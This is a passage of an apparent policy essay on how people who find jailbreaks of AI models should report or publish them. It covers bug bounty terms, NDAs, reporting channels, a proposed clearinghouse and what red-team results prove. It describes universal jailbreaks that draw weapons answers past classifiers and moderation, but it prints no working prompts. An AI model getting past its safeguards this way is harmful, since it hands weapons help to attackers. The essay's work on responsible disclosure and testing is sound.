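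The simple model also assumes that people publish everything or nothing. But one researcher might name the jailbroken model, another might describe the general method, and a third might mention which subjects it unlocked. Each could reasonably think their part harmless, yet a reader could combine the parts, much as Howard Morland assembled his account of the hydrogen bomb.

### Consulting others and following a rule

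The obvious remedy is for people who hold the same finding to compare their reasons before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that these people may not know who the others are, and that explaining a dangerous finding to more people can itself be the disclosure they are deciding whether to make. A tester can partly avoid these problems by describing the result without the technique and by asking the developer whether anyone else has reported the same flaw, although a developer has its own reasons to recommend silence.

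A tester who can't consult anyone can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than they think the prize is worth, because winning would suggest they had overestimated it. A tester can similarly ask whether publishing would still seem wise if everyone else who had the finding had decided against it. In a worked example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the estimated benefit should be before anyone acts, in units of the typical error. The threshold is zero for someone alone, 0.54 for each of two people, and 1 for each of four. To use this calculation, a tester would have to guess how many others have the finding, and few testers could put a number on the benefit of publishing a jailbreak.

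A simpler approach is for researchers to follow the decision of the group or a shared rule, whatever they privately think. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the unilateralist's curse, because only one person's error would then count. A majority vote is much more reliable, since in the example with ten researchers at least six would have to make the same mistake independently, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 6,800.

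Scattered jailbreakers will never hold a vote, but each can try to imagine how one would turn out. They can also follow an existing rule or help to make one, as biologists have done. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February. The Forum's tiers could serve the same purpose for testers who know about them and accept them. A hobbyist may neither know about the tiers nor accept them, and one such person is enough to bring the curse back.

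Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only people who have a jailbreak can take part, the vote excludes anyone who thought it wrong to look for one and nearly everyone whom a biological weapon might kill. Including them would probably make the group more cautious about publishing the technique, but might make it less cautious about naming the model, since the public has more to gain than the developer does from knowing which products are unsafe.

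Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the argument for the curse is correct but often unimportant, because society has other ways to catch mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials test for them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing a jailbreak for weapons questions involves all three, and there is no later trial to catch a mistake before people read the post.

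### When deference hides too much

The best-known counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak, so an imaginary vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the documents published. They add that people may more easily remember the unilateral acts that turned out well than those that turned out badly.

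An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further. It lists other people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that punishment, loyalty and conformity already suppress much independent action. On this view, people who want silence should point to a specific harm, not a general suspicion of those who act alone. But the essay makes an exception for sharing weapons technology, which it accepts warrants particular caution. That exception would cover a full set of harmful answers, but probably not the fact that a product is unsafe.

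A reader's comment below the essay makes a stronger objection, which is that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, a developer that prefers silence about a jailbreak is protecting its sales as well as the public, so its preference is weak evidence that silence is best. The Forum's tiers deserve a little suspicion for the same reason, because they reflect the thinking of its member companies. The tiers are easier to trust on withholding the technique, which independent researchers also want to keep private, than on withholding the name of a company's failing product.

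Deference can also go wrong when too many people have to agree. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse works in reverse when any one member can block a beneficial step. If a useful public warning needs the consent of ten people, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. An embargo covering several companies could fail this way if each can insist on more time.

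### What journalists leave out

A tester who wants to pressure a company without publishing the technique can go to a journalist, who then has to decide what to print. Newspapers regularly make such decisions. Bostrom and colleagues cite the choice of whether to publish an uncharged murder suspect's name, a celebrity's suicide (which others might imitate), or leaked government documents. They also point out that a single outlet can make a secret public, so the risk of disclosure grows with each journalist who knows it.

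At David Relman's request, The New York Times did not name the pathogen in his account. It disclosed more about Kevin Esvelt's transcripts. Dance's article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, gives the subject of three conversations in a sentence each and names the chatbot involved. Esvelt had withheld the most dangerous transcripts from the newspaper, so it could not publish or leak them.

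That matters because a story soon spreads beyond the people who handled it carefully. Other outlets, including bdnews24 and Mint, retold the BBC's report on Kimi. They could repeat the names of the models and the forbidden subjects, but not the details that Mindgard had withheld. A tester should therefore assume that anything he tells one journalist may eventually be published elsewhere, whatever that journalist promises.

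Journalists also give companies a kind of notice, because they normally ask for comment before publishing. Moonshot, for example, answered Mindgard only after the BBC had asked for comment. A reporter can ask for comment without naming the model in print, so a tester who is unsure about naming it publicly could let a reporter contact the company privately first. The company will take the enquiry more seriously, though, if it expects to be named in the article.

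### Publishing on principle

Some people think findings should normally be public, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out a moderate version of this position. Mindgard regards public disclosure as vital to security and wants users to know enough to protect themselves. By default, it publishes 30 days after its first report, with guidance on how to reproduce the flaw, although the policy also mentions a 90-day deadline. It may give more time to a developer that is making progress, such as one that has added a temporary filter while it retrains a model.

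Users can do little to protect themselves from somebody else's biological weapon, so user protection is a weaker reason to publish reproduction guidance here than in software. The guidance also lets outsiders confirm that the original finding was real and check whether a simple change to the prompt gets around a repair, in which case Mindgard may not count the repair as complete. A small group of vetted testers could do both with much less risk, if the developer agreed and they were free to report what they found.

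The staff of *The Progressive* had a political reason to publish. They believed, according to Bostrom and colleagues, that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite set policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that their article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get hydrogen bombs, but thought the benefit of undermining that secrecy was greater. People who distrust AI companies could make a similar argument for posting jailbreaks, since a prompt that anybody can try is harder for a company to deny than an expert's word. But the argument supports publishing only as much as the public needs to judge the policy, and readers can conclude that a company's safeguards are weak without being able to get past them.

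Others argue that attackers probably have the technique already. This is sometimes true, but people can easily overestimate what a feared opponent knows. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

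Mindgard departed from its default for Kimi. It published after 47 days instead of 30 and left out the details that would have let readers reproduce the jailbreak. Its policy gives it sole discretion over the timetable. Its Head of Research typically decides whether to approve a disclosure, and lawyers review one only if the executives think it necessary.

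## Bug bounties, confidentiality agreements and reporting channels

Mindgard could choose when to publish its Kimi findings, apparently because no contract with Moonshot restricted it. Testers usually give up that freedom when they join a bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for biological jailbreaks and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information. Testers who won't sign can still write to some companies, but may not get an answer.

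### What the two companies pay for

OpenAI opened its first bounty of this kind in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Under the rules in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the first person to get the model to answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat, would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.

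A later round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), took applications for only three weeks and added a requirement that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. The next round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the challenge to five biology questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI application for programmers.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced these rounds with an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to admit. The programme began with GPT-5.6, and after 27 July that was the only model it covered. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes, so outsiders can't easily find out whether the programme now covers GPT-6.2.

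A jailbreak is less likely to count as universal when the test has more questions. Suppose a technique gets an answer to any one question 80% of the time, and its failures are independent. In a single attempt, it would have about a 33% chance of clearing all five questions on a five-question test and earning the full reward, but only about an 11% chance on a ten-question test. A technique that reliably gets answers to four questions out of five earns only what OpenAI chooses to pay for a "partial win", although it might help an attacker a great deal.

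Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. The programme has run continuously since at least March 2026. Accepted participants receive the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. They submit reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. Anthropic bases payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are, using a private rubric that it applies at its "sole criteria and discretion".

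Both programmes now focus on biology, though OpenAI's first two rounds included chemistry and Anthropic's 2025 round concerned CBRN topics generally. A universal jailbreak would probably work on biology too, so its finder could still claim a reward. But the finder of a technique that worked only on chemical weapons would have no obvious claim under either programme's published terms.

Few results are public. In an earlier Anthropic challenge with eight levels, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four teams that passed every level shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and two used a different jailbreak for each level. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000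 hours on it in a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced new terms or results for its biology programme between August and November 2026.

### What participants may say

OpenAI's rules for all three earlier rounds included the sentence "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The July 2026 announcement mentions an NDA without repeating that wording, but nothing in it suggests OpenAI relaxed the terms.

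Anthropic's more detailed terms allow participants to say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, the other participants, details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it.

The company accepts no matching restriction. Anyone who submits data agrees that Anthropic may store, share and publish it indefinitely.

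### Reporting without joining

Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't accept permanent silence, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. That is slightly too strong. In the May 2026 version of the rules for its separate bounty on ordinary security flaws, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. It asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, and the rules don't mention an NDA for people who write to that address.

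They also promise those people very little. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its policy, but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether either promise covers them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to approach personal contacts at developers to get attention for their findings, which researchers without such contacts can't do.

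Researchers have worse options at other companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a paid bounty for universal jailbreaks. Meta's programmes covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) still excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

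Google sends people who want to report harmful content to the product itself, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its reporting tools. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are designed for complaints about a particular reply and have no place to describe the method that produced it. The method is the most useful part of a jailbreak report, because blocking one bad reply doesn't block the technique.

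SpaceXAI's bounty rules direct reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several seriously harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support under public criticism. The explanation is plausible, but nothing shows that it applies to SpaceXAI, where a neglected inbox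 would have led to the same silence. Ignoring a report is also poor legal protection, because the sender keeps a copy and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to fix the problem.

### An open channel for cybersecurity

Anthropic treats jailbreaks differently when they concern hacking. After the US government's export controls on Fable 5 ended, the company opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Researchers aren't paid, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock and would notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

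| Route | Covers | Payment | NDA | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on its biology questions | Up to $50,000 | Yes | Findings fall under the NDA |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on its biology questions | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Any jailbreak | None mentioned | None mentioned | No terms given |
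| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | None | No | Once Anthropic and the researcher agree the timing |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with model behaviour | None mentioned | None mentioned | No terms given |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks, but no comparable crisis had involved biology.

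The timing supports their explanation, but the subjects also differ. In describing its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when a researcher responsibly publishes a software flaw. That view may apply to some of the output of a hacking jailbreak, but much less to the output of a biological one. This difference could justify stricter rules for prompts and answers in biology, but it does not justify them for warning another developer, which needs the information for defence in either field.

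### The dispute over the agreements

Anthropic says it requires an NDA to protect the programme's confidentiality, but doesn't explain why the NDA should cover so much. OpenAI's announcements give no reason for requiring an NDA.

Developers could give good reasons for these agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who dislike the current ones, accept that a researcher who published before a fix could enable somebody to do serious harm. A contract makes that less likely, particularly if the researcher is annoyed about a rejected claim. The test questions also need protection, partly because if they leak, the developer has to write new ones before it can run another fair test. During some rounds, Anthropic also gives participants access to classifiers it hasn't yet launched, and it would probably admit fewer strangers if it couldn't stop them from describing what they saw.

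But these reasons apply only to particular items, and the concern about early publication lasts only for a limited time. An embargo that lasted until the fix would prevent early publication just as well. The questions could stay secret indefinitely even if researchers were free to say that a jailbreak had worked.

Technical details sometimes need protection for longer than an embargo lasts, since a blocked technique may still work on older models or other companies' products. The ban on disclosing resolved jailbreaks therefore serves a security purpose when it covers the prompt, but much less of one when it stops a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed for three weeks and is now fixed. To that extent, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

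Anthropic follows deadlines for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak for Claude's biological weapons refusals has no date after which she may disclose it. Anthropic's policy for software flaws has included a 90-day disclosure period, and new timelines will apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

The agreements may also stop researchers from warning others, but this is less certain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave first say that the agreements prevent disclosure to governments and other developers indefinitely, and later that disclosure to other developers is "legally ambiguous". The second description seems safer to rely on. Anthropic's public terms contain no exception for governments or other developers, but they summarise a contract that may contain further terms. A tester who has signed would still take a risk by telling Google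 about a jailbreak that worked on both Claude and Gemini, and she might have to wait for Anthropic's permission while Gemini remained vulnerable.

For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization", which its biology NDA seems to prevent. Anthropic also says in its security bounty rules that it will never try to restrict such reports. However, researchers must still wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they disclose a flaw in its own systems, and the rules set no deadline for that confirmation.

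Restrictive terms may also keep good testers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 round, users of the forum Hacker News complained that if the company rejected a submission, the participant would have no recourse and still couldn't talk about it. One said the subject interested him very much, but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on the social network X instead.

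It's unclear from forum comments how many capable people stayed away, and some who object to an NDA might not have found anything. But an NDA can't restrain people who don't sign it. If strict terms drive even one of them to post a working biological jailbreak in public, that could do more harm than ten participants describing fixed ones in general terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

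Anthropic has relaxed confidentiality terms before. Organisations that used Mythos through Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, as the programme matured, the company began telling them they could share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). According to Techzine, Anthropic said its partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. That reason is more specific than any the company has given for the biology NDA.

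### One form for many recipients

Even a researcher with no NDA has a lot of paperwork if a jailbreak works on several models. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that can pass AI flaws to CERT/CC, is meant to reduce this paperwork. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, drawn from developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures.

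Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed both. Claude, for instance, is available in several versions and through Anthropic's website, an API and other companies' products, and a jailbreak may work in one of these but not another.

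The figure of nine out of 12 overstates how open reporting is for weapons jailbreaks, because it includes an Anthropic form for security vulnerabilities and the Google reward programme that excludes jailbreaks. Neither company would offer the same terms for a biological finding. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

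The designers of one tool for reporting flaws consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more information. The tool therefore requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only those relevant to the case. It produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it.

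Reports sent to CERT/CC arrive in VINCE, the centre's system for coordinating responses to software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC staff and a related team for AI security incidents review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe their reporting tool at launch as a demo that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand can take a day or more. Preparing a single report would save much of that time, but developers would still have no obligation to read it.

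A weapons jailbreak also needs more careful handling than FLARE-AI's standard process provides. The tool preselects recipients based on what the report describes, and these can include incident databases as well as developers. A tester reporting an unfixed biological jailbreak would need to remove any database that publishes what it receives, although including such databases makes sense when the report is about a chatbot that gives biased advice. A question about weapons at the start of the form could remove them automatically.

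### Narrower agreements and clearer grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also report a jailbreak to government bodies and, if it affects several companies' models, to the other companies. Developers would publish their standard for judging severity, accept reports on many kinds of harm year-round, and regularly exchange jailbreaks and fixes.

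The proposal for NDAs fits the reasons for secrecy much better than the current terms do, because it would keep the dangerous details private but let researchers say that a safeguard had failed. The exception for governments needs a limit, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer only to "governmental institutions", and some governments are suspected of wanting biological weapons. A contract could list the agencies that a researcher may contact, such as the British and American institutes that test AI models. If she shares a jailbreak with another developer, the contract could require her to send it only to that developer's official security contact, provided there is one that accepts jailbreaks.

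Grading is the change that developers have most reason to resist. A company that admits its model has a universal jailbreak gives up a selling point, so it is tempted to decide that the answers weren't detailed enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even with FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and has contacts throughout the industry, companies dispute how serious the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't document individual disagreements. Testers also have an incentive to exaggerate, which strengthens the case for a third party because neither side is neutral.

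Anthropic judged the technique in the Amazon report about Fable 5 to be minor, but the government restricted the model because of it. Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but by then customers had lost access to the model. An assessor whom both sides trusted might have settled sooner how serious the technique was.

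Anthropic has since published a draft of how it would score cybersecurity jailbreaks, but it hasn't done this for biology. A full biological rubric would be harder to publish safely, because specifying exactly what a dangerous answer must contain gives away part of that answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that an expert could tell whether a submission qualifies. A rubric that detailed might reveal too much if it describes particular steps toward a weapon.

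A developer could get around this by publishing the scoring rules without the answer key. For instance, the rules could give a jailbreak the highest grade if it gets accurate answers to at least 80% of the private questions, with two outside biologists judging accuracy. OpenAI already has a similar rule, which requires one prompt to answer all five questions, but the company doesn't say who judges the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior executive would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics.

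Year-round reporting is partly in place. The criticism of short rounds on a single product fits OpenAI's earlier bounties well, but both companies had ongoing programmes by the time it was published in August 2026. The bigger gap now is in the subjects these programmes cover. Adding chemical weapons would require another set of private questions and chemists to grade the answers, which seems manageable for companies of this size. Nuclear weapons would be harder to add because the graders would need security clearances.

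The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share jailbreaks with each other. If they use it well, the NDAs matter less for flaws that affect several companies, because a researcher could report to one member, which could then warn the rest. But the researcher can't tell whether it did, and the agreement doesn't help developers that aren't members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use the channel. A yearly count of jailbreaks shared and the average delay before sharing would show this without revealing anything an attacker could use.

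### Who would pay for a clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would verify researchers' identities, accept reports all year, and grade them by a standard that developers helped write. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards it would pay researchers, help them publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

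Those statistics could put more pressure on companies than any of the other changes, because developers would expect the clearinghouse to publish their average repair times. The clearinghouse could leave out unfixed jailbreaks until a set date to avoid pointing attackers to models that are still vulnerable.

Checking identities would exclude some useful reporters, though. Someone who broke a developer's usage policy to find a jailbreak may prefer to stay anonymous, and a working technique is equally useful to the developer whoever sends it. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them.

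Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participating developers should fund the rewards, but they don't say who should pay for the staff, outside experts or secure computers. The total need not be large. If, to use invented figures, the clearinghouse paid $50,000 for each of 20 jailbreaks a year and employed 12 people at $250,000 each, rewards and salaries would come to $4 million a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

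Independence is a bigger problem than cost. If developers can stop paying whenever they like, the clearinghouse has a reason to grade leniently and keep embarrassing statistics vague. Contributions fixed several years ahead, perhaps in proportion to revenue, would reduce that pressure, but they wouldn't solve the problem of developers that refuse to join. The clearinghouse should still warn those companies, even though they would get the service for nothing and others might ask why they should pay. Otherwise people could go on getting weapons help from their models, and the potential victims have no say in which companies contribute.

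Governments could remove the free-rider problem by requiring payment or by funding the clearinghouse themselves. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a partial model in the United States, an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has agreed to take part, but the clearinghouse doesn't cover biological jailbreaks. A body run by one government might struggle to win the trust of developers and researchers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies whose open-weight models are among the easiest to misuse.

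Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this issue. One sent a serious report that SpaceXAI seems to have ignored, and the other runs an organisation that might get work from such a body. But their account of the existing programmes mostly matches the companies' published terms, and Longpre and colleagues independently found the same lack of sharing between developers.

### A store of working jailbreaks

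A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target, because anyone who broke into it could find techniques for several companies' models in one place, some of them still unfixed and already graded by how dangerous they were. Longpre and colleagues warn about this risk for any central collection of AI flaws. They designed FLARE-AI not to keep reports centrally, and a reporter can create a report without the tool's server storing anything.

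The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe couldn't work that way, because it would have to keep each report long enough to grade it, recognise duplicates and check the fix. They also suggest that it host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers, and it would need to keep those collections for much longer.

Developers already hold collections of the jailbreaks reported to them, and participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program submit theirs through HackerOne, which also serves many other companies. A clearinghouse would add another copy, because developers would still need the details to fix the flaws. That would increase the total risk of a leak, unless the clearinghouse persuaded researchers to stop keeping jailbreaks on their laptops or sending them to several poorly guarded inboxes.

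How much a shared reporting channel increases the risk of theft depends mostly on how long it keeps the jailbreaks it receives. Suppose it receives 50 serious ones a year. If it deletes each one after ten days, once the affected companies have confirmed their fixes, an intruder would find only one or two on an average day. If it keeps them for a year, the intruder would find about 50. Some would no longer work, but many might still work on older versions or open-weight models.

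After deleting a technique, the clearinghouse could keep the date, the grade and the names of the affected models, which are all it needs for its statistics. It has little reason to accept the models' harmful answers unless an expert must read them to grade the report, and the expert could do that on a computer with no internet connection. Shared training collections are harder to justify. They would help developers block whole families of jailbreaks, but they would also be the most valuable thing a thief could take from the clearinghouse, and the companies could exchange them directly through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

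## Whether a safeguard claim can be trusted when its evidence is secret

If a clearinghouse deletes each jailbreak once the companies have fixed it, the public will see a date, a grade and the name of a model, and will have to take them on trust. Developers and testers already ask for the same trust. For example, Mindgard and Moonshot disagreed about how well Kimi's safeguards worked, and neither published enough for a reader to tell which was right.

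Even a government test may not settle whether a safeguard works. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak of this kind. But the institute couldn't properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem had been dealt with.

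A sceptical reader would want to know whether the outside testing took place, whether it was hard enough, and whether OpenAI reported the result correctly. A named testing firm can confirm that it did the work, but readers can't judge how hard it tried unless they know who the testers were, how long they spent and what they could examine. Only somebody who has seen the raw results and is free to object in public can vouch for OpenAI's account of them.

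### What a clean result proves

If a tester makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and they all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, each attempt would have a 0.99 chance of failing, so the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At higher rates, it would be even lower. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. If 3,000 attempts all failed, the limit would fall to 0.1%, but no number of attempts would bring it to zero.

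The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester drew them at random from all the attempts he cares about. Red teaming rarely meets these conditions. If he tried ten techniques on 30 questions each, and a technique tends to work on nearly every question or on none, his 300 attempts amount to only about ten independent tests. If all ten techniques fail, he can conclude, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about 26% of such techniques work.

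Attackers don't make random attempts either, so a limit based on random attempts doesn't predict how often they could succeed. Suppose only one random attempt in 10,000 would find a particular universal jailbreak. A run of 300 would miss it 97% of the time, and the tester would report his 1% limit in good faith. That limit would be correct for random attempts. But an attacker learns from each refusal, changes his approach and borrows other people's ideas, so he might find the same jailbreak in an afternoon and then succeed nearly every time.

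A result measured in hours of skilled effort comes closer to what people want to know. In one bounty, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, this implies, again with 95% confidence, that finding one takes them at least 330 hours on average. That compares well with the British institute's six hours with GPT-5.5, though the testers, models and conditions all differed.

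The result is less reassuring for a product with millions of users. A thousand people who each try for an hour put in as much time as the whole bounty, and one of them may be more skilled than anyone who took part. The result also covered only universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic called the one that led to the model's suspension non-universal. The company's claim may therefore have been true but of little use to customers who lost access.

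### What a developer could publish instead

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards. It illustrates this with four models that are now old. The researchers had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with public chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

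| Model | Correct answers on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous, while the compliance rates alone would have put o1 in the same class as Gemini, although a jailbreak of o1 would probably have given an attacker much better chemistry than one of Gemini. At the time, according to FAR.AI, Anthropic published results only for versions of Claude that seldom refused, and Google only for Gemini with its safeguards on. OpenAI published both kinds of results for o1. Similarly, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals with and without the classifiers, which is how it found the flaw in an early version's training.

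Most of these measures can be public without giving an attacker much.

| Measure | What it tells a customer or regulator | What it tells an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' experience and hours of effort | How hard somebody tried | Roughly how long a jailbreak might take |
| Access, including which safeguards were on | Which layers the test covered | Almost nothing |
| Scores without safeguards | How much depends on the safeguards | Whether the model is worth attacking |
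| Scores with safeguards, under attack | How often the safeguards fail | Which model is weakest, until the fix |
| Time from report to confirmed fix | How quickly the company repairs flaws | How long a new jailbreak is likely to last |
| Failed attack prompts | What the testers tried | Starting points for better attempts |
| Private questions and the model's answers | Whether the score means anything | Possibly the hazardous information itself |

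If a model could help with a weapon, the last two rows should stay private. A poor score under attack can be withheld until the weakness is fixed, for the same reasons as the name of a weak model. The other rows could be published on the day of release. The Frontier Model Forum, whose reporting tiers are otherwise cautious, recommends publishing the general level of risk before and after safeguards. A company could also publish a complete test on stand-in questions, though readers would still have to guess how well the result applies to questions about weapons.

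The jailbreak statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published could easily make a company's safeguards look better than they are. A developer with no channel for reports would have no jailbreaks on record, and one that graded its own reports could call the worst ones minor. A company that fixed nine jailbreaks in two days each and a tenth in 200 days could truthfully report a median of two days, so it should also publish the longest delay. A jailbreak should count as fixed only after somebody outside the company has tried the old technique, and obvious variations on it, against the repaired version. By that standard, OpenAI had not yet shown that it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak when Transformer wrote about it.

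A company can still mislead readers with these numbers by choosing which tests to report. If a developer runs five independent red-teaming campaigns, and each has a 30% chance of missing a real flaw, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will miss it. The developer could then report only that campaign, with accurate figures for hours and access. To prevent this, the developer could register every campaign with an outside checker before testing starts. It would also have to show the checker the unfavourable results.

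### Government institutes and regulators

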